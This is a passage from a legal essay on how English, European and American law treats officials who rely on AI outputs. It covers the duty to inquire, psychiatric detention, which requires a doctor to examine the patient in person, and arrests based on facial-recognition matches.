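Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had done neither. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, and a selection procedure could be less than satisfactory without being unreasonable. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a tolerable procedure without the teachers.

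This duty to inquire is limited. In R (Plantagenet Alliance Ltd) v Secretary of State for Justice (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what to look into and how far. A court may not intervene merely because it would have asked more questions. It may intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, which means the missing information must be important enough to make the decision irrational. The Court of Appeal added in Balajigari (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant facts.

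Cases about detention show that the limit leaves room for quite demanding inquiries. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) traces these cases from 2014, when judges held that the Home Secretary must make reasonable inquiries into the health of anyone being considered for immigration detention, but that the mere possibility of mental illness does not require "a full trawl" of medical records. The High Court considered a harder case in R (AH and IS) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (2025). Both men had earlier left immigration detention because of serious mental health problems, and both harmed themselves or tried to after officials detained them again.

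Mrs Justice Jefford held that officials must look at a detainee's history as well as their present condition when mental health is in issue. Officials needed more than a "series of snapshots without context and background", and if something happened in detention that gave grounds for review, they had to seek further information. For AH, that meant considering his earlier diagnoses and whether anything had changed. The Home Secretary conceded that IS's detention was unlawful. She had kept him detained partly because she wrongly believed that his appeal hearing was imminent, even though others had repeatedly pointed out that it was only a case management hearing.

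The ruling rests on a particular Home Office policy for vulnerable detainees, so it does not oblige a custody officer to read years of records before detaining someone overnight. But it is a warning about AI output that covers only a short period, such as a summary of the latest interview or a score computed from this week's entries, even if that output is accurate. If the output mentions a recent attempt at self-harm, the signer has a reason to look for what came before.

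### Asking about the tool itself

Huq mainly argues that an official's duty to inquire should cover the software as well as the person. When an AI system materially influences a decision, he says, a reasonable official should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much they must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily they rely on the output. He wants to fill the gap that data-protection law leaves when a human is meaningfully involved in a decision but strongly influenced by the AI.

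Suitability raises Lord Diplock's first question again. A two-year forecast is unsuitable for decisions in the custody suite, and more testing of its accuracy would not change that. Reliability is about how often the tool is wrong, and for whom. An average error rate is a poor measure of reliability if the tool mostly errs by labelling harmless people as dangerous, or if its errors fall mainly on one ethnic group.

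Judges have given some support to asking such questions. Sales would have courts examine whether the official considered a similar list, including how the tool performs in live use, whether its inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and how certain it is that those inputs cause the predicted result. In R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had broken its statutory equality duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. That duty comes from the Equality Act, however, whereas Huq wants the common law to impose a comparable duty for every AI-assisted decision.

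According to Huq, the textbook writer Paul Craig thinks the duty to inquire should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and doubts that the ordinary irrationality test is strict enough. Craig suggests that courts review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate. The more an authority relies on an AI recommendation, the more the rationality of its decision depends on the system's reliability, so courts can expect fuller inquiries without lowering the threshold for intervening.

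AH and IS lends Huq some support, since Jefford required detailed inquiries in that case and, on Kumar-Banerjee's reading, did so without redefining the duty. Craig's worry still seems justified when the inquiries were limited. A police force that had read only the manufacturer's own accuracy claims might persuade a court that some reasonable force would have been satisfied with them. Under Craig's approach, the court could ask whether that was enough inquiry for a decision to lock people up. At least for detention, his approach better suits the stakes, though courts may reach the same result through human rights law without adopting a special rule for AI.

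Whichever version applies, the custody officer cannot test software at three in the morning. It therefore makes sense for the force to investigate the tool before using it, and to tell officers plainly what the output measures, how often it is wrong and when not to use it. The officer then has to ask about the man. If the force never investigated the tool, the officer can hardly do so during the night, and the honest course is to decide without the score. Some forces may not have the records they would need to investigate. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, an article on public bodies' failure to collect systemic information, presents the same duty to inquire as one way to challenge such failures in court.

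### Automation bias as a legal error

A signer can meet most of these standards on paper and still defer to the machine out of habit. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) considers how the established grounds of review might deal with this problem. English courts do not currently recognise automation bias as a separate ground. In law, "bias" usually means that the decision-maker had a stake in the outcome or had prejudged it, so the word gives a claimant little help. Sales quotes a broader definition, any factor that could prevent an objective judgment, which might cover excessive trust in a computer. But the claimant would be asking the court to apply that definition to a sincere official who had nothing to gain.

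The other doctrines are easier for a claimant to use. An officer who treats the label as settling the matter has fettered their discretion. One who sees "high" and stops looking may have left out a relevant consideration, such as the man's record of turning up to court, or failed to make an obvious inquiry. The law recognises each of these as an error. Research showing that people tend to over-trust software helps to explain how such errors happen and gives a judge reason to look closely at a signature, but the claimant must still point to something that this officer ignored, failed to ask or refused to reconsider.

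## Detaining a psychiatric patient: the duty to see the person

The minister in McQueen could rely on a summary because his statute did not prescribe how he should inform himself. By contrast, the Mental Health Act 1983, which applies in England and Wales, allows a hospital to detain a patient under its main civil powers only if two doctors have "personally examined" the patient and the person applying for the admission has "personally seen" them. During the pandemic, the courts had to decide whether a video call met these requirements. The cases were not about AI, but the judges' reasons bear directly on what a program could replace.

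### Who signs, and what each signer judges

Section 2 lets a hospital detain someone for assessment for up to 28 days. Section 3 lets it detain them for treatment, at first for up to six months. Mr Justice Lane sets out the procedure in the High Court case *Derbyshire Health Care NHS Trust v Secretary of State for Health* (2023). Two doctors examine the patient and recommend admission in writing. An applicant then decides whether to apply, and the completed application gives the hospital authority to detain the patient. No judge takes part at this stage, although the patient can later ask a tribunal for discharge. In an emergency, section 4 allows detention for 72 hours on one doctor's recommendation.

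The applicant is usually an approved mental health professional (AMHP), often a social worker, whom a local authority has approved for the role. A doctor cannot be an AMHP. The patient's nearest relative may apply instead.

| Signer | Contact with the patient | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approved for special experience of mental disorder | Personal examination | Whether the patient meets the medical grounds |
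| Second doctor, who should if practicable know the patient if the first does not | Personal examination | The same question, as their own opinion |
| AMHP | Has personally seen the patient within the last 14 days, and interviews them | Whether detention in hospital is the most appropriate way to provide care |
| Hospital managers | None | Whether the papers appear to be in order |
| Responsible clinician, at renewal | Examination | Whether the grounds still exist |

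Under section 2, the doctors must believe that the patient has a mental disorder serious enough to warrant detention for assessment, and that the patient ought to be detained for their own health or safety or to protect others. Under section 3, they must believe that treatment in hospital is necessary and that the hospital cannot give it without detaining the patient.

The AMHP has to answer a wider question than the doctors do and does not have to follow them. Two psychiatrists may rightly think that a woman is psychotic and at risk, but the AMHP can still refuse to apply for her detention after learning that her sister can stay with her and a crisis team can visit twice a day. In Baum and Laux's terms, the procedure has three gates, and any of the three professionals can stop the detention.

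The hospital managers' check is much weaker. They may act on an application that appears valid, but that does not make the detention lawful. In Re S-C (1996), a social worker applied for a patient's admission although she knew that his father, his nearest relative, objected. The managers could rely on the papers, but the Court of Appeal still held that the patient was entitled to habeas corpus.

A doctor may lack the authority to sign for reasons the form does not show. In 2012, the government discovered that four regional health authorities had let other bodies approve doctors for this work, although the authorities had no power to delegate those approvals. This put thousands of detentions in doubt, and Parliament passed an emergency Act to validate the approvals retrospectively, much as it later tried to do for the internment orders in Adams.

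### The 2025 Act

Parliament has reformed the grounds for detention, but the new grounds do not yet apply. The Mental Health Act 2025 received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025 (Fitzpatrick and Viggers, *The Mental Health Act 2025*, 2026). The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) lists revised detention criteria among the Act's main changes. Signers will have to consider whether serious harm may come to the patient or someone else, how likely that harm is, and how soon it would occur. The Act also shortens the first period of detention for treatment from six months to three, and autism or a learning disability alone will no longer be enough for detention under section 3.

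Doctors and AMHPs still sign under the 1983 grounds because only part of the Mental Health Act 2025 is in force. The provisions that began on 18 February 2026 mainly concern tribunal timetables, conditional discharge and transfers from prison (Mental Health Law Online, *Mental Health Act 2025*). Two more sections followed on 6 April, one of which extends the Human Rights Act to certain private care providers (Mental Health Law Online, *Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026*). By mid-2026, the government had given no timetable for the rest (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *Mental Health Act resources*). The health minister Zubir Ahmed told Parliament in April that the year's priority was a revised code of practice (Ahmed (2026), in *Mental Health Act 2025*). Dalley, Woods and Crackett expect the reforms to take ten years to phase in (*Preparing for the Mental Health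 Act 2025*).

When the new criteria do apply, they may make risk scores more tempting, because forecasting models are built to estimate "how likely" and "how soon".

### The video call in Devon

In response to the Covid-19 pandemic, NHS England issued guidance allowing assessments by video call. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Personal examination and the MHA FAQs following the Devon judgment* explains that NHS England acknowledged in the guidance that only a court could settle what the Act meant. Devon Partnership NHS Trust, which employed doctors who made these recommendations, asked the High Court to declare remote assessments lawful, and the Health Secretary supported the trust. Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Chamberlain heard the case on 13 January 2021, according to ICLR's *Regina (Devon Partnership NHS Trust) v Secretary of State for Health* (2021), and refused the declaration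 nine days later.

The trust's best argument was that "personally" could mean only that the doctor must do the examination instead of sending someone else, and a psychiatrist examining a patient by video is still doing it. The trust's barrister even suggested that a telephone call might count.

The Devon judges, whose reasons Lane later quoted at length in Derbyshire, read "personally" and "examined" together. They asked what Parliament would have understood by the whole phrase in 1959, when it passed the Act from which the 1983 wording comes. Video examinations would then have been "the stuff of science fiction", so a medical examination meant a doctor in the room. The history of the phrase supported this reading. Victorian doctors had signed blank certificates of insanity for asylum owners to fill in. In Hall v Semple (1862), a doctor who had committed a man later admitted that his only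 evidence of insanity came from the man's wife. Parliament wanted to stop doctors from certifying patients they had not visited, as well as from delegating the job.

The judges also considered what a doctor may notice during a psychiatric examination, such as shaking, the smell of alcohol or scars from self-harm. Taking the patient's temperature or blood pressure may reveal a physical illness behind the apparent psychosis. The court rejected a compromise that would have let each doctor decide when a visit was necessary, because a doctor who has not visited may lack the signs that a visit is needed.

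Two constitutional reasons also supported the result. Judges usually exercise powers to take away liberty, so courts read a statute that gives such a power to anyone else "particularly strictly". Parliament could relax the rule just for the length of an emergency, whereas a court interpretation that relaxed it would have remained after the pandemic ended.

The BMJ (2021) reported that the judges said they were "acutely aware" of the difficulties their reading would cause, but left it to Parliament to deal with them. The government then discussed an amendment with interested groups but decided against it. The UK Government's *Reforming the Mental Health Act* records a broad consensus that professionals needed to be in the room.

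The requirement protects patients from careless detention, but it can also delay their assessment, which cannot begin until the right people arrive. *Mental health crisis care* (2026), a report by HSSIB, the body that investigates patient safety in England's health service, found that delays in these assessments and shortages of beds can leave people in emergency departments for long periods. Such stays may make their condition worse.

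### Derbyshire and the search for a consensus

Devon left open what the law required when a clinician renewed an existing detention. Section 20 requires the responsible clinician, who has overall charge of the patient's case, to "examine" the patient, but it does not include the word "personally". Section 20A uses the same verb for extending community treatment orders, which let patients live outside hospital subject to conditions and possible recall. Derbyshire's mental health trust argued that clinicians renewing detention usually know their patients well and can safely examine them by video.

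Lane disagreed. He thought the quality of the examination was more important at renewal. The clinician may be a locum who took over the case last week, while a doctor making a first recommendation may have known the patient for years. Only one clinician has to report at renewal, compared with two doctors at admission, and later renewals can last a year. He also relied on the presumption that a word has the same meaning throughout an Act.

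The trust also argued that statutes are "always speaking", so old words can cover new inventions. For example, "vehicle" in an Act from 1800 can include a car. Lane accepted the principle but held that a new thing must fall within the old word uncontroversially, and he found no consensus that remote examinations would always be as good as those in person. The mental health charity Mind supplied evidence about remote care from a survey of 1,914 people and 11 interviews. Patients described calls that crashed and a fear that relatives could overhear them. Lane acknowledged the limits of this evidence but thought it instructive. He also noted that a clinician on a call cannot be certain the patient is alone.

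In Lane's view, Parliament had not given clinicians a choice between remote and in-person examination, though he accepted that a remote examination might sometimes be medically preferable. An hour on video with a psychiatrist who has treated the patient for years may be better than a hurried examination in person by a stranger. The trust did not appeal, according to Cross (2023), who acted for the Health Secretary.

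Lane declined to lay down a rule on whether a clinician must examine a patient before initially making a community treatment order. Section 17A, which governs that step, does not mention an examination, and he thought the need for one could depend on the facts.

PQR, the patient in the dispute, gained little from it. A psychiatrist who was shielding from Covid had reviewed his community treatment order by telephone in 2020. The Upper Tribunal's *PQR v Derbyshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust* (2024) confirms that the mental health tribunal could not rule on whether the order was valid. According to Mental Health Law Online's *PQR v Derbyshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust*, the judge preferred to treat the extension as effective until someone had it set aside, because otherwise the tribunal would have had no power to consider the patient's application. Lane pointed PQR towards judicial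 review but warned that he might be out of time. A patient who learns years later that an examination was inadequate may therefore find it hard to do anything about it.

### What an AI output can add to the examination

The cases establish that a doctor who has not been physically present with the patient cannot give a valid recommendation, however good their other information. If a live video conversation is not enough, neither is a risk score, a summary of the nursing notes or a transcript of someone else's interview. The same is true for the AMHP who applies for the detention and the clinician who renews it.

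Neither court considered whether a doctor may read an AI output before or after the examination, but the law very probably allows it. Under the Act, signers should already use other sources. At least one doctor should preferably know the patient already, and the responsible clinician must consult other professionals before renewing detention. Lane held that Parliament wanted these examinations to be as effective as possible, and a summary that mentions a forgotten head injury could help. But a signer who reads "history of violence" before entering the room may interpret the patient's fear as a threat.

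The law is less clear when a doctor attends, spends a few minutes with the patient and signs a recommendation that software has drafted. The main objection in Devon does not apply, because the doctor was physically present. But the recommendation is a statement of the doctor's own opinion. If the software composed the clinical reasons from the file before the doctor arrived, the document begins to resemble the Victorian certificates, except that the text was written before the signature. A court could well find that the doctor had not formed the opinion they signed, though this would extend the existing cases. It is safer for the doctor to write down what they saw and concluded before opening any draft.

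Software that listens to the examination and then drafts a note is easier to defend. The doctor still has to check more than the quotations when correcting the note, because an audio recording cannot capture a tremor, a smell or a long stare at the door. The Devon judges gave signs like these as reasons for the doctor to be physically present.

Their objection to letting doctors choose when to visit probably also applies to software that sorts patients by whether they need a visit. The program would work from records or a call, without the cues that might show its answer was wrong. A busy service could lawfully use it to help decide whom to see first, but a visit is compulsory for anyone the service wants to detain, whatever the program recommends.

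If trials showed that an AI system diagnosed patients more accurately than psychiatrists did, a future litigant could argue that the consensus Lane found missing now exists, and that "examine" covers what the system does. The strict reading of detention powers and the history of the phrase would still count against that argument. Section 12 also requires the "practitioners" who sign to carry out the examination, and a program is not a registered medical practitioner, so Parliament would almost certainly have to change the Act.

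### The European minimum and the Dutch telephone call

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits the detention of people "of unsound mind". In Winterwerp v the Netherlands (1979), the European Court of Human Rights required objective medical expertise to establish a true mental disorder, except in emergencies. The disorder must be serious enough to warrant confinement, and confinement may continue only while the disorder persists.

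In Varbanov v Bulgaria (2000), a prosecutor ordered a man confined for a psychiatric examination without first asking a doctor whether it was necessary, and the court found a violation. It held that the authorities should normally consult a medical expert beforehand, though in urgent cases they may do so immediately after the arrest. If the person refuses to be examined, an expert must at least assess the file. The assessment must be based on the person's current mental health, not solely on past events.

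The Convention is therefore more flexible than the English statute about how the expert reaches an opinion. It has still required a medical expert, and a score on its own would be a weak substitute for one. Many scores are built largely from old records, which raises a problem under the rule about past events. Varbanov allows a file assessment only where an examination is impossible, and it does not override section 12 in England and Wales.

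Dutch law, which is also subject to the Convention, allows further exceptions to seeing the patient in person. A mayor can order emergency psychiatric detention, and a court must authorise its continuation. In a case from just before the coronavirus outbreak, the psychiatrist had spoken to the patient only by telephone, and the judge had held the hearing by telephone too. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld the authorisation, the legal news site Advocatie reported. The court still treated physical presence as the starting point and preferred video to sound alone, but it accepted that in the circumstances nobody could responsibly have met the patient in person. A Dutch health ministry paper (Ministerie van VWS) noted that psychiatrists were doing many care-order assessments by telephone or video during the pandemic, with little case law to guide them.

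The same court was strict about who could make the medical statement and whether they had signed it. In June 2020, it quashed an order because the certifying psychiatrist had recently treated the patient, according to *Vergoeding advocaatkosten in twee instanties* (2023). In January 2022, it held that a judge was wrong to grant a care order when the psychiatrist had not signed the statement, according to Groen (2022), in *Medische verklaring niet ondertekend door de psychiater, aansluitende zorgmachtiging ten onrechte verleend*. The involvement of a judge may explain some of the flexibility about telephones. The Devon judges read the English Act strictly partly because no judge authorises detention under it.

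### Reviewing police detention by video

The police faced a similar dispute two decades before Devon. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, an inspector not involved in the investigation must review an uncharged suspect's detention within six hours, and then at least every nine hours. Kent Police wanted inspectors to conduct these reviews by video link. In R v Chief Constable of Kent, ex parte Kent Police Federation Joint Branch Board (2000), the court held that the reviewing officer had to be at the station in person.

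Parliament changed the law within about a year. The Criminal Justice and Police Act 2001 provided for reviews by telephone and allowed ministers to authorise the use of video. In 2017, Parliament also let superintendents use a live link when deciding whether to extend detention, if the suspect consents after legal advice. In a custody review, unlike a psychiatric examination, the inspector mainly has to hear representations and check the grounds, so less is lost by doing it remotely. But these provisions still have a human officer conduct the review, so they give no support to a force that wants software to do it.

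### How independent the two doctors are

Two recommendations protect a patient better than one only if the second doctor could have reached a different answer. The law does something to secure this. Regulations made in 2008 stop all three professionals from coming from the same clinical team, except in urgent cases, and restrict business and management ties between them. But the doctors may examine the patient together and sign a joint form. The preference for a doctor who knows the patient also pulls against independence, and it is close to the opposite of the Dutch rule. (This second doctor is not the one who gives a second opinion on compulsory medication.)

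It is hard to establish how often the second doctor disagrees, because the official annual statistics count only completed detentions and leave out assessments that end with one doctor declining to sign. The statistics also do not record whether a signer used AI.

The digital tools visibly used in these assessments mostly handle logistics. Platforms such as S12 Solutions help AMHPs find available doctors and complete the statutory forms, which signers in England have been able to send electronically since December 2020. They can widen the choice beyond the few doctors an AMHP usually rings, which should help independence. They may also favour whoever can come soonest, even though the Act gives preference, where practicable, to a doctor who knows the patient.

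Predictive tools have so far been used mostly at an earlier stage than the decision to detain. In 2022, Garriga and colleagues published a model trained on the records of 17,122 patients in Birmingham that predicted mental health crises over the next 28 days. When clinicians tried it, they found its predictions useful for managing caseloads or reducing risk in 64% of cases. It was designed to help teams decide whom to contact, not whom to detain.

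If a score or summary from such a system reached both doctors before the assessment, it could weaken the safeguard without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose each doctor would wrongly recommend detention in one in ten cases where it was not justified. If their errors were independent, both would do so in one in a hundred such cases. If both adopted the same mistaken summary, the figure could rise to one in ten, even though two doctors had signed the form. An AMHP can guard against this by asking each doctor separately what they observed during the assessment and whether they had formed a view before reading the summary.

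## Arresting someone on a computer's match

A doctor who recommends detention under the Mental Health Act must examine the patient in person, but police officers often arrest people they have never met, because of a colleague's briefing, a witness's description or a database entry. An AI system can now supply a suspect's name, and courts have begun to decide how much suspicion its match supports and who must hold that suspicion.

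In England and Wales, section 24 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act lets a constable arrest someone without a warrant if the constable has reasonable grounds for suspecting them of an offence. The constable must also reasonably believe that the arrest is necessary for a listed purpose, such as a prompt investigation. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution sets a higher threshold. Reasonable suspicion allows an American officer to stop someone briefly, but an arrest requires probable cause, which is a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed a crime, though well short of proof. A computer's match that establishes only reasonable suspicion could therefore support an arrest in England and Wales, but would justify no more than a brief stop in the United States.

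### Whose suspicion it must be

In O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (1997), a constable in Northern Ireland arrested a man after a superior said at a briefing that the man had been involved in a murder. Anti-terrorism law allowed the arrest only if the constable had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The House of Lords upheld the arrest, although the evidence about the briefing was scanty. An officer may act on second-hand information without first proving it true, but the arresting officer must personally suspect the person, for reasons in their own mind. A superior's order is not enough, because the statute gives the power to the constable, who has to answer for using it.

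In Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire (2001), the Court of Appeal in England held that an incorrect entry on the Police National Computer could give an arresting officer reasonable grounds. Officers had checked a car and found an entry suggesting that someone in it might have a gun. Lord Justice Simon Brown added that when the situation is not urgent, an officer may have to inquire further before making an arrest.

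Neither case involved AI, but together they suggest that a face match can be a ground for suspicion if the officer knows what it is. A constable who knows that software found a likeness between the suspect and a blurred image of a burglar can weigh that evidence, whereas one who knows only that a name is on a list of people to arrest is following an order, even if no human gave it.

Hough helps the police less than it may appear to, because the officers there had a warning about a gun and needed to act at once. A face match is evidence of a resemblance, and police often run the search on footage that is days or weeks old, so they usually have time for the further inquiry that Simon Brown had in mind.

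In American law, the arresting officer's own reasons matter less, but someone in the chain that led to the arrest must have had adequate grounds. In Whiteley v Warden (1971), the US Supreme Court accepted that officers may act on a police bulletin without knowing the evidence behind it. The arrest is unlawful, however, if the officer who issued the bulletin lacked probable cause. If each officer relied on the one before, and the first relied on an unverified match, nobody had adequate grounds for the arrest.

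### What a face search returns

The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of a defendant in Ohio, explains how facial recognition searches work. Software turns the image of an unknown person into a numerical template and compares it with templates of known faces, such as those in arrest photographs. It gives each comparison a similarity score and usually returns a list of candidates, with the most similar at the top. The person the police want may be anywhere on the list, or not in the database at all. An analyst then decides whether any candidate is worth pursuing.

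In one Detroit search, the list had 73 candidates, at most one of whom could be the right woman, so a candidate picked at random had at most a 1.4% chance of being her. The ranking improves those odds, but nobody can turn a rank into a probability without knowing how often the wanted person is in the database. An analyst chooses from the list, but in research that the ACLU cites, people making such choices were wrong about half the time. Some of that research dates from 2015, and better software may now rank the right face higher, but it cannot find someone whose photograph is not in the database.

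In *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, Yu and Wessler count fourteen people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. The fourteenth, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, was wanted in Maryland, where she had never been. An error rate cannot be calculated from this count because nobody knows how many arrests began with a match. The count is probably too low, since, according to the ACLU, police often do not tell defendants about the search.

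### A match and nothing else

Alain Vizcay Osorio accuses Ryan Kilmer, a police detective in Florence, Kentucky, of relying solely on facial recognition to identify him as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He then sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

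Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. A face match alone is not such a conclusion, because it only links a name to an image. A detective still has to connect the person in the image with the crime. In this case police may well have had an image of the crime but a match to the wrong man, so the missing step was checking that he was the person in the image. An obvious first check would have been where he was when the cheque reached the bank.

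Osorio also relies on the department's own policy, which he says treats matches only as investigative leads. Breaking a policy does not in itself violate the Constitution. Under the Kentucky League of Cities' model police policy (2025), a proven violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. But the Florence policy may still help Osorio, because a detective whose department forbids him to treat a match as an identification would struggle to claim that he was not warned.

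Kilmer denies wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, an American doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Meredith refused him immunity for now. At this early stage a judge generally assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Kilmer skipped the checks, and he can still dispute the facts.

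### The detective who won

In Woodruff v Oliver, the police appeared to have more evidence than a computer's match. The *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the events. In January 2023, a man in Detroit reported that an armed robber had taken his car after he spent several hours with a woman he did not know. A woman later returned his phone to a petrol station, and Detective LaShauntia Oliver submitted images from the station's camera for a face search. The images were not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead and eyebrows.

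An investigator narrowed the 73 candidates to one, Porcha Woodruff. An analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. Another detective put a photograph of Woodruff in a line-up, and the victim picked her out. Oliver then wrote the request for an arrest warrant, a captain approved it, a prosecutor authorised it, and a magistrate signed it. Police had also caught a man driving the stolen car, and he told them that the woman was called Trinidad and was his Facebook friend. Looking through his Facebook friends would have been a sensible next step.

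Twelve days after the warrant request, officers arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Oliver saw at once that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video. By then eight officials had played a part in the identification or the warrant, and their work proved hard to undo. Oliver told her superior, but believed that she could not disregard a valid warrant. She could not reach the prosecutor, and when she told a magistrate that the police had the wrong woman, the magistrate replied that she needed a prosecutor or judge to dismiss the warrant. Woodruff went home on bond that evening and then to hospital with contractions. The charges lasted another 19 days. In England and Wales, by contrast, a custody officer who learns that the grounds for holding someone no longer apply must normally release them immediately.

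Woodruff sued Oliver and lost in August 2025. Judge Judith Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons", but a warrant that looks valid usually defeats a claim for false arrest. Woodruff had to show that Oliver had lied to get the warrant, or had been reckless about the truth, and that she would not have got it otherwise. There was no evidence that Oliver had known that Woodruff was pregnant or that the line-up photograph was eight years old. Oliver had seen a record of a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm but had not seen one on the woman in the video. Levy thought that failing to mention this might have been negligent but was not shown to be deliberate or reckless. She also found no legal authority requiring officers to investigate further when they know of nothing that suggests innocence.

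Levy did not decide whether the face match had undermined the warrant. The ACLU, as an outside adviser to the court, argued that the match had spoiled the line-up. A face search picks out people who look like the culprit, so if the match is wrong, the victim sees an innocent lookalike in the line-up and is likely to choose her. Levy called the ACLU's arguments about the technology compelling but could not rule on them because Woodruff had expressly declined to adopt them. The ACLU seems to be right about the line-up. A line-up tests a match only if the witness can notice something the software missed, and that is much less likely when the software has picked someone who resembles the culprit. Detroit police now forbid officers to seek a warrant based only on a match and a line-up.

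The two rulings are compatible on most points because the cases differ. Osorio says the match was the only evidence against him, whereas Oliver also had the victim's identification of Woodruff. Osorio also complains about what the detective left out about the match, an argument that Woodruff gave up. Meredith was ruling on allegations, while Levy had the evidence. The rulings do conflict on immunity. Levy thought Oliver would probably have had it even if the match had undermined the warrant, because nobody had cited a similar enough earlier case. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court above both judges, could settle the question.

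### What the magistrate needs to know

A warrant requires a magistrate's signature as well as the police officer's. In Johnson v United States (1948), the US Supreme Court said that a "neutral and detached magistrate" should draw the inferences from the evidence, because an officer trying to catch a criminal is poorly placed to do so. Neutrality rules out a magistrate with a stake in the case. In Coolidge v New Hampshire (1971), the Court held a warrant in a murder case invalid because the state attorney general who was leading the investigation had issued it himself. Illinois v Gates (1983) set a fairly relaxed test of probable cause but still required the magistrate to make a judgment, not just ratify other people's bare conclusions.

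The statement "Police identified the suspect" is a bare conclusion if the magistrate cannot tell how police made the identification. The magistrate can ask, but has little reason to ask about software that the officer never mentions. Research on review times also suggests that magistrates spend only minutes on many warrants.

In State v Tolbert, a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, a street camera recorded a man being shot in February 2024, but the picture was too unclear to identify the killer, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk near a building the killer had run towards. They took images of him from a shop's camera and sent them to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview AI, a face-search company. The search returned eight photographs,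 two of which showed Qeyeon Tolbert.

The detective asked a judge for a warrant to search Tolbert's flat. *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025) quotes his affidavit, in which he wrote that the police had "received an identification" through the centre of the suspect, who was on parole at that address. He did not mention facial recognition, the other candidates, or the search report's disclaimer that results were only leads and that investigators had to verify them independently. The judge signed the warrant the same day. Police found a gun and clothing in the flat, and a grand jury charged Tolbert with murder.

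An American court tests such an affidavit under Franks v Delaware (1978). The defendant must first make a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that the warrant depended on it. If he proves the falsehood at a hearing, the court strikes out the false material and asks whether the rest shows probable cause. If not, the court voids the warrant and excludes whatever the search produced. Misleading omissions can count as false statements.

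In January 2025, the trial judge compared the centre's identification to a tip from an anonymous informant and excluded the evidence. The appeal court reversed that decision in September because Franks requires a finding that the affidavit was false or misleading, and the judge had not made one. On 6 January 2026, the trial judge found that the detective's statements had been deliberately false or reckless and that the rest of the affidavit did not show probable cause. The judge excluded the evidence again, and the state appealed three days later.

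The state has a respectable argument that the detectives had enough evidence for a search without the match, and another judge might agree. Before they asked for any search, the detectives had seen a man who resembled the killer walk away from the area around the building, and they later watched him go in and out of its front entrance. They had also compared the shop images with other pictures of Tolbert. Tolbert's lawyers replied that cameras showed the suspect entering a different building on the night of the murder. The Record reported the prosecutors' view that excluding the evidence had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge", so a case may collapse because of how a detective described a match, even if the match pointed to the right man.

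The disclaimer may have encouraged the detective to be vague, since it also barred officers from using the results in "any court filing". He could have respected that by leaving out the identification and relying on the video, but he included the identification without its source. According to the ACLU's brief, the centre's email had described only a "likely match" based on similar facial features, so he also made the identification sound more certain than it was.

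Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes a broader version of this problem. Police use AI to find a suspect, gather ordinary evidence about that person, and then give the court an account that begins with the ordinary evidence. Even a very careful magistrate who reads that account can approve a case against someone who merely looks like the offender. English law also addresses this by placing a duty of full and frank disclosure to the court on anyone who applies for a search warrant without the other side present.

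Robert Dillon's lawsuit in Florida may test what happens when officers hide evidence that points away from the match. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon alleges that a face search wrongly flagged him as the man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He lived five hours away and says he had told police he had never been there. The ACLU of Florida (2026) says a search of number-plate records found no trace of his car near the restaurant. Dillon accuses the police of concealing such evidence when they applied for the warrant, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

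These are allegations, and a missing number plate is fairly weak evidence of innocence, since a man can travel in someone else's car. But if Dillon proves that officers knew about the search and kept it from the magistrate, he will have a fact in his favour that the police deliberately withheld, which Woodruff did not have.

### The European rule for passenger data

EU law is more specific about checking a match before acting on it, at least for air passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. The unit compares the data with police databases and set criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In Opinion 1/15 (2017), on a planned agreement with Canada, the EU Court of Justice noted that automated analysis always has some margin of error. It therefore required someone to re-examine each hit individually,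 by non-automated means, before the authorities take any measure that harms the passenger.

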